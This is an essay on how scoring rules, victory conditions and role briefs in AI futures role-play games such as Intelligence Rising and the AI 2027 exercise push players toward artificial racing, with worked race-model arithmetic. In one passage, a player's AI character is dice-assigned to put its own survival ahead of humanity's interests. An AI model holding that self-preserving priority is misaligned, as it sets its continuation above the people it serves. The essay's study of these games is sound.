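# Victory conditions, scoring and player incentives in AI futures games

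## What AI futures games are and how players get their goals

An AI futures game is a role-play or tabletop exercise in which people act for governments, technology companies and sometimes AI systems while AI advances over several turns. One player might be the president of the United States and another the head of a Chinese AI lab, and in an afternoon they play through a decade or more of research, diplomacy, espionage and accidents. A facilitator runs the game, deciding the results of the players' actions and narrating what happens in the rest of the world. In the debrief afterwards, the facilitator reveals hidden facts and the group discusses how things turned out.

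AI futures games descend from wargames, which armies have used since the late eighteenth century to teach strategy. One long-running example is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge got the idea for it from a three-person role-play he joined in 2017, which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". The early versions were free-form. The designers later fixed the roles, each actor's powers and the dice rules, and later still added victory conditions. A more recent example is the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, which the AI Futures Project built around its published scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

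### One turn of play

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes how a turn worked in the early versions of Intelligence Rising. In the more structured version, eight players filled two roles in each of four organisations. The United States and China each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research.

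The facilitator opens each turn with a "world update", the news since the last turn. Then the players negotiate. The American president may press Alphabet to keep a result secret while Alphabet's head of research asks whether Tencent would support a joint safety standard. Each team then commits to its public actions, such as a new law or a product launch, and its private ones, such as a hidden research project or an attempt to steal a rival's research.

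Each organisation also has a limited supply of AI "talent" to divide between research, which unlocks more advanced technologies, and development, which turns unlocked technologies into products and capabilities. The facilitator rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a player briefing for Intelligence Rising, a 5 or a 6 on a six-sided die is a success. If a project needs only one success, one unit of talent gives it a one-in-three chance and three units give it about 70%, so teams can improve their odds by concentrating talent on one technology or luring away a rival's researchers. The facilitator reports the results to the teams directly or saves them for the next world update. A game usually runs for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years.

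Avin and his co-designers introduced the talent limit to explore competition for scarce inputs, and because they thought the resulting tension would push players towards more creative solutions. Some of the competitive pressure in such a game therefore exists before players are given goals.

Other games handle turns differently. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an advertisement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session in which half an hour of play covers one to three months and the facilitator, called "Reality", rolls dice only when an outcome is uncertain. In Contrary Research's game, five teams privately submit their decisions to an AI game master, which resolves them all at once without dice.

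### Ways of giving players a goal

Steven Wills, who moderated a panel of wargaming experts in 2023, told the audience that wargames are "not necessarily about winning", as Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) reported. Robert Rubel, then chairman of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, held that games rest on players trying to win: Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls it a tacit assumption of the craft that players make the best decisions they can. There is no real conflict here. Wills was talking about why a sponsor runs a game and Rubel about what the people inside it do. A ministry can run a game purely to learn something and still need its players to try hard. But what trying hard amounts to depends on the goal that the designers hand out, and they have five common ways of doing so:

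- A victory condition is a stated result that makes one player or team the winner. For example, the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, wins the game.
- A point score adds up what a player achieves. A company might earn one point for each product it releases and three for each new level of technology it reaches.
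- A collective loss condition is a stated result in which every player loses: if any team switches on an unsafe AGI, the game ends and nobody wins, whoever was ahead.
- A role brief is a text that sets out whom the player represents and what that actor wants, usually several things at once. The American president might want a lead over China in military AI, low unemployment and a second term.
- An open-ended objective is an instruction to pursue the role's aims, with no declared winner and no score. The player learns that they run a Chinese AI lab and should act as its head would.

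Designers often combine individual wins with shared losses. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* lists two ways to win, holding a clear lead in one kind of power or safely developing a transformative AI, and two disasters in which everyone loses. The briefing doesn't rank losing together against losing alone, so players have to decide for themselves which is worse. A player who is behind and unlikely to win by ordinary play may well decide differently from the leader.

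When a role brief contains several aims, the player has to decide how to weigh them. In the scenario for Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, an eight-player game about American politics and AI companies, the president has pledged to fire all federal workers within four years and also has to revive the economy and strengthen national security. These aims conflict, and two sensible players could weigh them differently. A brief can also be a single sentence that settles the character's most important choice. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI system in an AI 2027 exercise, where a dice roll at the start fixed his character's values. The roll went badly, so his AI, though not evil, would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

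Briefs also affect how players interpret facts. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave subjects identical data, and the subjects' forecasts differed significantly depending on their roles. Even in a game without scoring, a player whose brief describes a rival as a threat may read an ambiguous research announcement as evidence of a secret programme.

The open-ended objective is in one sense the most neutral of the five, since nothing on paper rewards racing. Avin and colleagues asked players to try to bring about a world in line with their role's goals, within real-world constraints. This requires players to know what those goals are. In the early games, many players had at least some idea of what an American president cares about, but few could say the same of a technology company's chief executive or a head of AI research. A player without that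 knowledge has to guess, and can easily fall back on the stereotype of a ruthless executive. Players can therefore still have an incentive to race when there is no score, and observers have a harder time seeing it because it comes from the players' own assumptions.

Scores and victory conditions can be absolute, measuring what a player achieves regardless of the others, or relative, measuring how a player compares with them. Suppose two AI companies start level, and over the game one gains three points and the other five. Under absolute scoring both have done well, but under relative scoring the company with three has fallen behind and would have done better if neither had gained anything. The extreme case is a zero-sum score, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a set of simulated nuclear crises played by language models, uses a zero-sum score.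 A single "territory" balance, which represents strategic advantage in general, moves towards one state or the other, and the game ends if it moves far enough. This balance does not reward the two states for avoiding a disaster together.

When players see the score also affects how they play. If the score is visible throughout, everyone knows who is ahead, and a trailing player can work out when caution no longer helps. A score that the facilitator reveals only in the debrief can't guide decisions from turn to turn, though players who know the formula will still play to it and may keep a private tally. In the early Intelligence Rising games, players assessed how well their own role had done against its goal after the facilitator revealed the hidden state of the world. A game with no official score can still show players many numbers. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a text-completion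 product adds one to a company's budget and an automated propaganda capability adds one to soft power. Anyone who has played board games will be tempted to raise such numbers, even without being told to.

### What the games are for

People run AI futures games to teach, explore possible futures and inform policy, and many games do more than one of these. CSER wants Intelligence Rising to make very powerful AI and its risks feel plausible to officials, company staff and students. It also wants to use the game to pass on lessons from AI governance research and to study how these people think about the problem.

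Rubel advises building in as much fidelity as the game's purpose needs and leaving out anything that might obscure what the game is meant to bring out. He notes that even chess and Go, which keep nothing of war except conflict, have been praised by wise generals as preparation for battle. How much a distorted incentive matters therefore depends on how someone wants to use the result.

Teaching can tolerate more distortion than other uses of these games. A class might race to AGI in three hours, skip the safety work and end in catastrophe. The students will have felt the pressure to be less cautious when a rival makes progress. That experience is useful even if the victory condition pushed them to hurry, just as a flight simulator is useful even though engines fail in it far more often than in real flights. Avin and colleagues openly accept a similar distortion. Their games assume fast technical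 progress, partly because this makes the setting more dramatic, and they tell players about this bias in every debrief. The teaching goes wrong only if students leave believing the game was a forecast.

Unlikely choices are useful when a game is meant to explore possible futures. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. In a game with four teams, each taking two actions per turn for five turns, about four of the 40 actions would be long shots. These can reveal possibilities that nobody had considered, but they make the game a poor way to estimate how often something would happen, because one long shot that succeeds in the second turn can shape everything after it. A distorted goal harms exploration more than an odd action does, because it pushes every move in the same direction and narrows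 the range of futures the game can reach. For example, if every team is trying to be first, players won't learn what a government content to be second would do.

Games meant to inform policy have the least room for unrealistic player goals, although this depends on the kind of claim. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency managers learned that they had to request federal disaster help formally. That was true whatever the players' goals were. An AI game could similarly show that no ministry has the authority to shut down a data centre. Claims about what governments or companies would choose depend far more on whether the players' motives are realistic, because those motives produced the choices. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* presents the record of Intelligence Rising as validating the alarm about runaway competition, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's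 creators, told Axios he would like to show the game to the Trump administration to demonstrate the need for coordination. There may be such a need, but even a race that teaches this lesson well is evidence for it only to the extent that the players raced for reasons that real leaders share.

Play can still be evidence of that kind. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting the decisions people make in conflicts. Both experts and novices did very badly when the researchers asked them to imagine themselves in the other side's position. People who took on the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the real decisions. Role-play seems to capture something that imagining a role alone misses, which is a reason to care whether the players' goals are right.

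### Artificial racing

Rubel uses the term "game artifact" for a defect in a simulation that corrupts its chain of cause and effect. In his example, an umpire looks up the outcome of a battle in the wrong table, which taints every decision that players base on that outcome. Bad decisions by capricious or negligent players can also be artifacts, and he thinks these are harder to detect.

Artificial racing is speed or risk-taking that is caused by the game's goals and rules, and that the real actor would not choose in the same position with the same information. Even careful players who reason well can produce it, because the fault lies in what the designers asked them to do. The Montréal organisers ask players to act as the actor realistically would, "given its knowledge and incentives", though the instruction does not guarantee that they will.

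Both conditions in the test, information and position, matter because players differ from real leaders in each. Players often have information that no real leader has. They know that the game ends at about five o'clock, that transformative AI is coming because the game is about it, and sometimes exactly which events count as catastrophe. A real president, unlike a player, answers to voters, courts and allies and has to live with the result. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke's remark that nobody can duplicate the strain a commander is under when making a decision in combat, and the same presumably applies to a chief executive deciding whether to release a system that might be dangerous.

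Differences between a game and the real situation can also make players more careful than real actors would be. If the rules include a collective loss condition, every player knows that unsafe AGI is a disaster, whereas a real executive might sincerely doubt it and press on. Players' restraint therefore does not show that real actors would hold back, and a game without a race can be as poor a guide to real behavior as a game with one.

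Not every race in a game is artificial. Suppose a player running an AI company cuts a safety test short because it is the last turn and only the leader wins. That choice is artificial, because real companies have no last turn. In another session, the player cuts the same test short because a rival is two months behind and investors are getting restless. A real chief executive might well do that. The two moves look identical in a record of moves alone, so the facilitator has to ask the players for their reasons to tell them apart.

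## How a scoring rule changes a player's best move

One way to tell an artificial race from a realistic one is to ask players for their reasons. Another is to calculate whether a player's best move changes when the odds of winning and of catastrophe stay fixed and only the score for each outcome changes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work of this kind starts from.

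### Teams that trade safety for speed

In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its position in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish.

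A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could go above 1, for teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival win, but they leave that case out.

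In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, where µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, the teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins, but when it is small they are close enough that a little recklessness can decide the race.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. On the other side, the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has just added ε to the chance of disaster. Further cuts pay until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

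s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if µ is at least e × n. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both settle at s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halve the enmity and both choose complete safety. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80% at e = 1 and still 60% at e = 0.5.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, with an exception when each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

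Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and the safety level s it can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity e. A lead of 0.3 allows s = 0.3 at e = 1 and s = 0.6 at e = 0.5. At low enmity and low µ, public information can be safer than private information, but knowing nothing is still the safest.

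This may not carry over to AI futures games, but if it did, a visible scoreboard would make players more reckless. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces much of the model's pessimism to a sharp cutoff in its rules: the team with the higher figure wins for certain, however small the margin. A team slightly behind can then gain the whole prize by giving up a little safety, which is worth doing at almost any level of enmity. One commenter on the post argues that ignorance makes the model safer mainly because it smooths out this cutoff, and that real competition has few such cutoffs.

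The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that rises gradually. A player should then move resources from safety to speed only if enmity, the proportional loss if the rival wins, is greater than the proportional fall in the chance of a safe result divided by the proportional rise in the chance of winning. Suppose two equally careful players each have an even chance of winning and an 80% chance of building a safe AI. One could lower its chance of building a safe AI by 1% and raise its chance of winning by 4%, both relative to their present values. The ratio is a quarter, so the change is worthwhile only if enmity is above about a quarter. A game has the cliff if the player with the most research points wins outright. Settling research with dice, as Intelligence Rising does, makes the chance of winning rise more gradually.

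### The same odds under different scores

A simplified example shows what enmity does to a single decision. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let d be the chance of catastrophe and w the player's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The player scores 1 for winning, 1 − e for a rival's safe success and 0 for catastrophe, so the expected score is

(1 − d) × (1 − e(1 − w)).

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the Armstrong model. The expected payoff in that paper has the same form, with w equal to 1/n because all n teams are equally likely to win.

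Suppose that racing gives the player an 80% chance of winning and a 40% chance of catastrophe, and that care gives a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of catastrophe. When enmity (e) is 1, racing scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and care scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. When e is 0, racing scores 0.6 and care scores 0.8. Racing is the better move when e is above about 0.45.

Suppose a trailing player can either hold back or attack the leader, perhaps by sabotaging a data centre. Holding back gives a 5% chance of winning and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Attacking gives a 25% chance of winning and a 60% chance of catastrophe. Attacking is the better move only if enmity is above about 0.87.

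| Enmity | Racing | Care | Trailing player attacks | Trailing player holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Only the score differs between the rows, while the technology, rivals and risks stay the same. This gives a more exact test for artificial racing. If the game sets enmity at 1 but a real company would behave as though its enmity were 0.3, the player races where the company would have been careful, and the race is artificial. If the company's real enmity is 0.6, it would have raced too, so the unrealistic victory condition exaggerates the appeal of racing without changing what the player does.

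The rule "only the winner scores" sets enmity at 1. A player gets nothing whether a safe rival wins or the world ends, so the formula simplifies to (1 − d) × w, the chance that the world survives and the player wins. Catastrophe affects the score only by preventing a win. The designer may never have meant to claim that a rival's safe success is as bad as the end of civilisation, but players who follow the rule literally will act as though it were.

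The example so far keeps the rival's behaviour fixed. Suppose instead that two equal teams each choose between racing and care, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if both are careful, 40% if one races and 60% if both do. If catastrophe is avoided, a lone racer wins 80% of the time, and two teams that made the same choice are equally likely to win. When only the winner scores, two careful teams get an average of 0.40 each. A team that races against a careful one gets 0.48 and leaves the other with 0.12. If both race, each gets 0.20. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other team does, but when both race, each gets half of what it would have got if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two people whose sensible choices leave both worse off. The dilemma disappears when enmity is zero (e = 0), because care is then better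 whatever the other team does. With these odds, racing becomes the better choice once enmity rises above about 0.71.

So when a session ends in a prisoner's dilemma, the scoring rule may have created it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar criticism of the policy debate. They accept that racing is the dominant strategy if outcomes are ranked as its advocates rank them, but they dispute that ranking. They think advocates overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how much one country's racing leads others to race.

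### Players with nothing left to lose

At e = 1, the trailing player's best move is to attack, which raises its chance of winning from 4% to 10% but triples the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 60%. If an attack gives the player a 25% chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided, attacking is the better move at any catastrophe risk below 84%. At 84%, the player's overall chance of winning is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, the same as if it held back. A player with no chance of winning scores zero whatever happens, so it has no reason under the rules to care whether everyone else survives.

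Designers add a collective loss condition to make players afraid of unsafe AI. This works on a leader, who has a likely win to protect. It can still fail, because a player who has already lost is no worse off if everyone else loses too.

In *Twilight Struggle*, a two-player board game about the Cold War, a nuclear war ends the game and the player whose turn it is normally loses, while the opponent wins. A nuclear war with a winner is unrealistic, but *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* (2023), a blog post, explains why the rule is good design. If both sides lost, a player who was behind could start a war out of spite to make the opponent lose too. Because the opponent wins instead, the player who is behind always does better to play on and hope, so the rule still produces realistic behaviour.

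At e = 1, a beaten player is indifferent between a rival's victory and catastrophe. A spiteful player prefers catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues set aside. More hopefully, a commenter on the blog post points out that a leader who knows a beaten opponent could wreck the game has a reason to keep the scores close, so that the opponent still has something to play for. In an AI futures game, the leader might offer a trailing country a share in the benefits of the leader's AI before sabotage is that country's only option.

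Another possible fix is to score catastrophe below defeat. If a player loses D points in a catastrophe instead of scoring zero, then at e = 1 the trailing player's attack is worth 0.10 − 0.6D and holding back is worth 0.04 − 0.2D. Any penalty above 0.15 makes holding back the better move. Racing is harder to deter because the player stands to gain more from it. In the first example, the penalty has to exceed 1.2, which is more than the value of winning. All this assumes that the player's own restraint makes catastrophe less likely.

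*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The leader pays a cost I, and the follower pays nothing. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader gains V while the follower gains little or nothing. Otherwise both players lose D. Because a player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether leading or following, that loss cancels out when the player compares the two. If the follower gets nothing from a safe AI, leading is the better move whenever V is greater than I/π.

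Suppose the cost is 10 and the AI has an even chance of being safe. Each player prefers leading to following once the AI is worth more than 20, whether a catastrophe means a loss of 100 or 10,000. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 120 or 10,020, respectively. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region without making players any less willing to go first.

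The result depends on the follower facing the same risk as the leader. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first probably survives, so a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan says their result differs from his because they model the choice before a race begins, while his players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster, and perpetual racing is sustained when that risk is low but not when it is high.

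These models conflict less than they seem to. A bigger penalty encourages restraint when holding back leads to a safer world, but not when a rival will deploy instead. In a game, which case applies depends on the rules and the other players. If another team can launch next turn with the same modifier on its safety roll (the dice roll, adjusted for safety work, that decides whether an AI is safe), holding back doesn't make the world safer, so the penalty doesn't change the player's best move. The penalty can still matter if the teams can agree to stop and check on each other.

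### Last turns and winning lines

Much of the restraint in a long game comes from fear of retaliation. Suppose two labs have a pact to share safety tests. A lab that breaks it gains three points immediately, but the other lab then stops cooperating, and the breaker loses two points in each remaining turn. Breaking the pact with four turns still to come therefore gains three points and loses eight, while breaking it on the last turn gains three and loses none.

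If both players know which turn is the last, their pact can fail before then. Each expects the other to break it on the final turn, so a player who breaks it one turn earlier has no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning applies to the turn before that, though few players will follow it all the way back to the first turn. But a facilitator who announces that there is time for one more turn removes the main reason for keeping promises when the AI systems in the game are at their most powerful.

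An uncertain ending keeps players somewhat afraid to break the pact. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave their laboratory race a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. At that rate a player can always expect four more rounds on average, so a player who broke the pact would lose an expected eight points, however late they broke it.

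Some last-turn effects could also occur in real life. If the first country to deploy a superhuman AI would permanently dominate all the others, deployment would be a last turn, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. Tan expects verified limits on research to slow a race during development but become unstable in this final "breakout" stage. However, real leaders wouldn't know in advance when the last turn would come, and it wouldn't be the same for all of them.

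Threshold scores create a different kind of recklessness. Suppose a team needs ten points to win and has seven on the final turn. A careful project adds two points for certain. A rushed one has a 30% chance of adding four and otherwise adds nothing, for an average of 1.2 points. A team that wants as many points as possible picks the careful project, but a team that needs ten to win picks the rushed one, because nine points are worth no more than seven. If it had eight points, it would choose the careful project and win. If it had four, it couldn't reach ten with either project, so the threshold would give it no reason to prefer one over the other.

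Players therefore gamble most when they are just short of the winning threshold. Intelligence Rising's briefing sets a threshold of this kind by letting a team win with a clear lead in one type of power. If a team playing a government has been cautious all afternoon, then suddenly rushes out an untested system because it needs three more points to win, observers could easily conclude that governments panic as powerful AI approaches.

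### Racing without much hatred

In newer models, rivals can race even when they would much rather lose than risk catastrophe, so a designer who lowers enmity may not always prevent artificial racing.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every player scores −1 if there is a catastrophe. Otherwise, the losers score 0 and the winner receives a prize, whose size can differ between players. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player's choice. A prize of 0.1 is a tenth the size of the loss from a catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.09. Polborn finds that even with a prize this small, the players can end up with no restrictions if slightly stronger technology raises the chance of winning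 enough.

A player who is more careful than the least careful rival gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so every such player loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival. Among the players, only the one who values winning most affects how safe a level they can sustain. That level also depends on how much greater strength raises the chance of winning. In the formula that Polborn uses, a technology 10% stronger than its one rival wins 52% of the time when strength matters little. When strength matters much more, it wins 87% of the time, and even a small prize is worth a large risk. In a game, one player with a fiercely competitive role brief could lead a whole table of cautious players to loosen their restrictions.

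Manhattan Project physicists faced a real choice of this kind when they worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, Compton's statement implies an enmity of zero. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, the calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn thinks such precision was fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model of the explosion.

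*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the most recent of these models. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows them down. As more firms share the industry's resources, more of those resources go into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda gave the reason in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026): "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

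A player can follow that logic without spite or an unusual victory condition. One who keeps racing while saying that the race is mad may be portraying a real chief executive fairly. In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. A game in which players cannot make binding promises removes this option, so some of the racing that follows is due to the missing rule, however the game is scored.

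These models differ on the effect of adding players. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms mean more risk, as Armstrong and colleagues mostly did. In Polborn's earlier model, the worst case is two players if the prize is small, because each extra rival makes a slight advantage less likely to decide the contest. Whether a fifth team makes a session more reckless depends on how the rules divide resources and whether they require safety tests for only the winner's AI or for everyone's.

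Gan tries to measure how much of a race between three AI labs comes from the prize, which is commercial leadership. The labs also race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which would be true even without a prize. In his baseline, the labs get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same pace for all of them, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of this gap in risk. But the two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

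Those percentages are less certain than they look, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model chose to do so. The contest's share therefore includes whatever the other forces can't explain. Even so, taking away the prize in a game should remove a large part of the racing, though a player with no victory condition would still have some reason to go too fast.

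### How far the arithmetic goes

All these results depend on odds that somebody has to supply. In the worked example, racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and is better than care above an enmity of 0.45. If the facilitator thinks the chance is 25%, that threshold falls to 0.12, and nearly any competitive player should race. At 55% the threshold rises to 0.74, and beyond 70% racing is never better, even if only the winner scores. The results depend just as much on how far racing improves the chance of winning. If it raises that chance from 30% to only 40%, instead of to 80%, racing is no better than care even at an enmity of 1.

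So a facilitator can produce or prevent a race without changing the victory condition, by making safety rolls easier or harder. Two facilitators with different views about AI could run the same rulebook and get opposite results, and both might conclude that the players had revealed something about governments. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post that disputes the usual reading of the race, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. In a game, everyone plays under the same odds, often without being told what they are. Players who don't know the odds will act on their own guesses, which may depend more on what they have recently read than on the rules.

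Players with low enmity may also try to win if they think their rival's AI is less safe than their own. Suppose a player doesn't mind who wins, but thinks that its own AI has a 70% chance of being safe and the rival's only 50%. It should try to win, for everyone's sake. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the players who are most afraid of unsafe AI may race hardest. If each side's role brief describes the other as careless, both will feel this incentive, even though they can't both have the safer AI.

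The arithmetic also depends on players trying to maximise the score, and many don't. *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* describes players who want to win by as much as possible, players who end the game as soon as they are one point ahead, and players who fight for second place once first is out of reach. The last group behave as though enmity were well below 1, regardless of the rules. According to gamesushi's *Semi Cooperative Games*, an entry in an online handbook of game design, many groups ignore who wins individually in games where everyone can lose together, while others fight over the individual win and almost forget the common threat.

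The way a game is presented may matter as much as its scoring rule. A commenter on the board games post compares two games in which either one player wins or everyone loses. In *Castle Panic*, players defend a single tower in the middle of the board, and most of the commenter's groups don't bother to count the points that would decide the winner. In a *Doctor Who* game, players move separate markers along a track, and some players decide that if they can't win, nobody will. This is one person's experience with a few groups of friends, and the two games differ in other ways. But AI futures games often show progress as a track with a marker for each lab, and that alone may make players race, even before they hear a victory condition.

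## What existing AI games tell players to achieve

No AI futures game gives its players a numerical level of enmity. Players infer one, usually without noticing, from what they read in the rules and role briefs about winning, losing and playing a part, so small differences in wording can matter a good deal. Intelligence Rising is the best example, because its designers rewrote the goals but kept the same subject and much the same actors.

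### Intelligence Rising before anyone could win

In the first two years, players largely set their own goals. Across more than 30 games, they took roles ranging from heads of government to weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations. Avin and colleagues tried two ways of preparing them. In some sessions, the facilitator talked to each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to ask which strategic questions interested them and work out their role together. In others, the facilitator announced the available roles and left players to read up on them. The conversations probably produced clearer goals, but the facilitator, who also judged the players' actions, had then helped set those goals.

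According to CSER, these games typically continued until radically transformative AI appeared, meaning AI that changes most of life and society in practically irreversible ways. Players ended with a description of the world. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, but universal basic income and other social services kept the public mostly content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

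The rules provide no way to decide which president did best. A player who wants prosperity and a player who wants prestige could both finish the game satisfied, and no rule rewards either of them for reaching AGI first.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers turned the exercise into a tabletop game during a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. They drew a technology tree, a diagram of which discoveries a team needs before it can pursue others. They limited each team to two free-form "policy actions" a turn, so that attention became scarce. They also gave every team numbers for hard power (mainly military), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. A separate number, "world chaos", covered whatever made the world less stable, including the possibility that AI hype would distract governments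 from inequality or climate change.

The four team numbers helped the facilitator decide whether actions worked. Players still learned whom they were playing from character and organisation sheets, and this suited the questions Avin and colleagues wanted to explore. One was how companies balance risky basic research, which might lead to transformative AI, against products that make money sooner. A designer who tells the company's player that transformative AI wins the game settles that question before play begins.

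### Two ways to win and two ways to lose

The designers formalised victory and loss conditions for the online version, which they began testing in April 2020. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* lists them under the heading "How do I win?" A team wins in either of these cases:

- One of its four powers (budget counts as a power) is 3 higher than the next highest and stays that way for a full turn.
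- It safely develops a transformative technology. This can be AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised AI systems that together can do what an AGI could.

Everyone loses in either of these:

- Global stability reaches 0.
- Someone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

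"Next highest" presumably refers to the other teams' scores for the same power, which makes this a relative score. Say that China has 6 points of cyber power, the United States has 4 and the two companies have 3 each. China needs to widen its lead by one point, either by adding one to its own score or by taking one from the American score. A joint project that gives both countries two more points leaves China as far from victory as before. If China reaches 7, its three rivals have a full turn, with two actions each, to cut its lead. The rule therefore forces rivals to respond quickly to a lead in cyber power that other governments might otherwise only have complained about.

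Power and budget, which began as tools, now also counted toward victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that states often build up power because it is a way to win. Companies have a similar incentive to release products, since a larger budget brings them closer to victory. In the online version, AI applications have "concerns", harmful consequences that players can try to mitigate. Unaddressed concerns lower global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. The company keeps the extra budget from its product, while all four teams share the loss of stability. A team that repairs the damage uses one of its two actions, and its rivals share the benefit.

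Real companies face much the same temptation, so haste that comes from this part of the rules isn't obviously artificial. But the designers also set the game up so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments to clean up, unless the governments act early on regulation or foresight. When companies outrun their regulators in the game, the result therefore partly reflects the designers' existing view of technology policy.

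The other route to victory is to build safe transformative AI. Several teams can do this, and a team doesn't have to be first. Each team that deploys a system makes its own safety roll, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

This rule removes the prize for being first, but it still gives a team that comes second a reason to deploy. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe, and one team has already decided to launch. The world has an 80% chance of survival if a second team holds back, and a 64% chance if it launches too. Under the earlier formula, holding back is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) to the second team, while launching is worth 0.64, provided that a shared win is as good as a sole one. Launching is therefore the better move whenever enmity (e) is above 0.2, a level that even a mildly competitive team can exceed.

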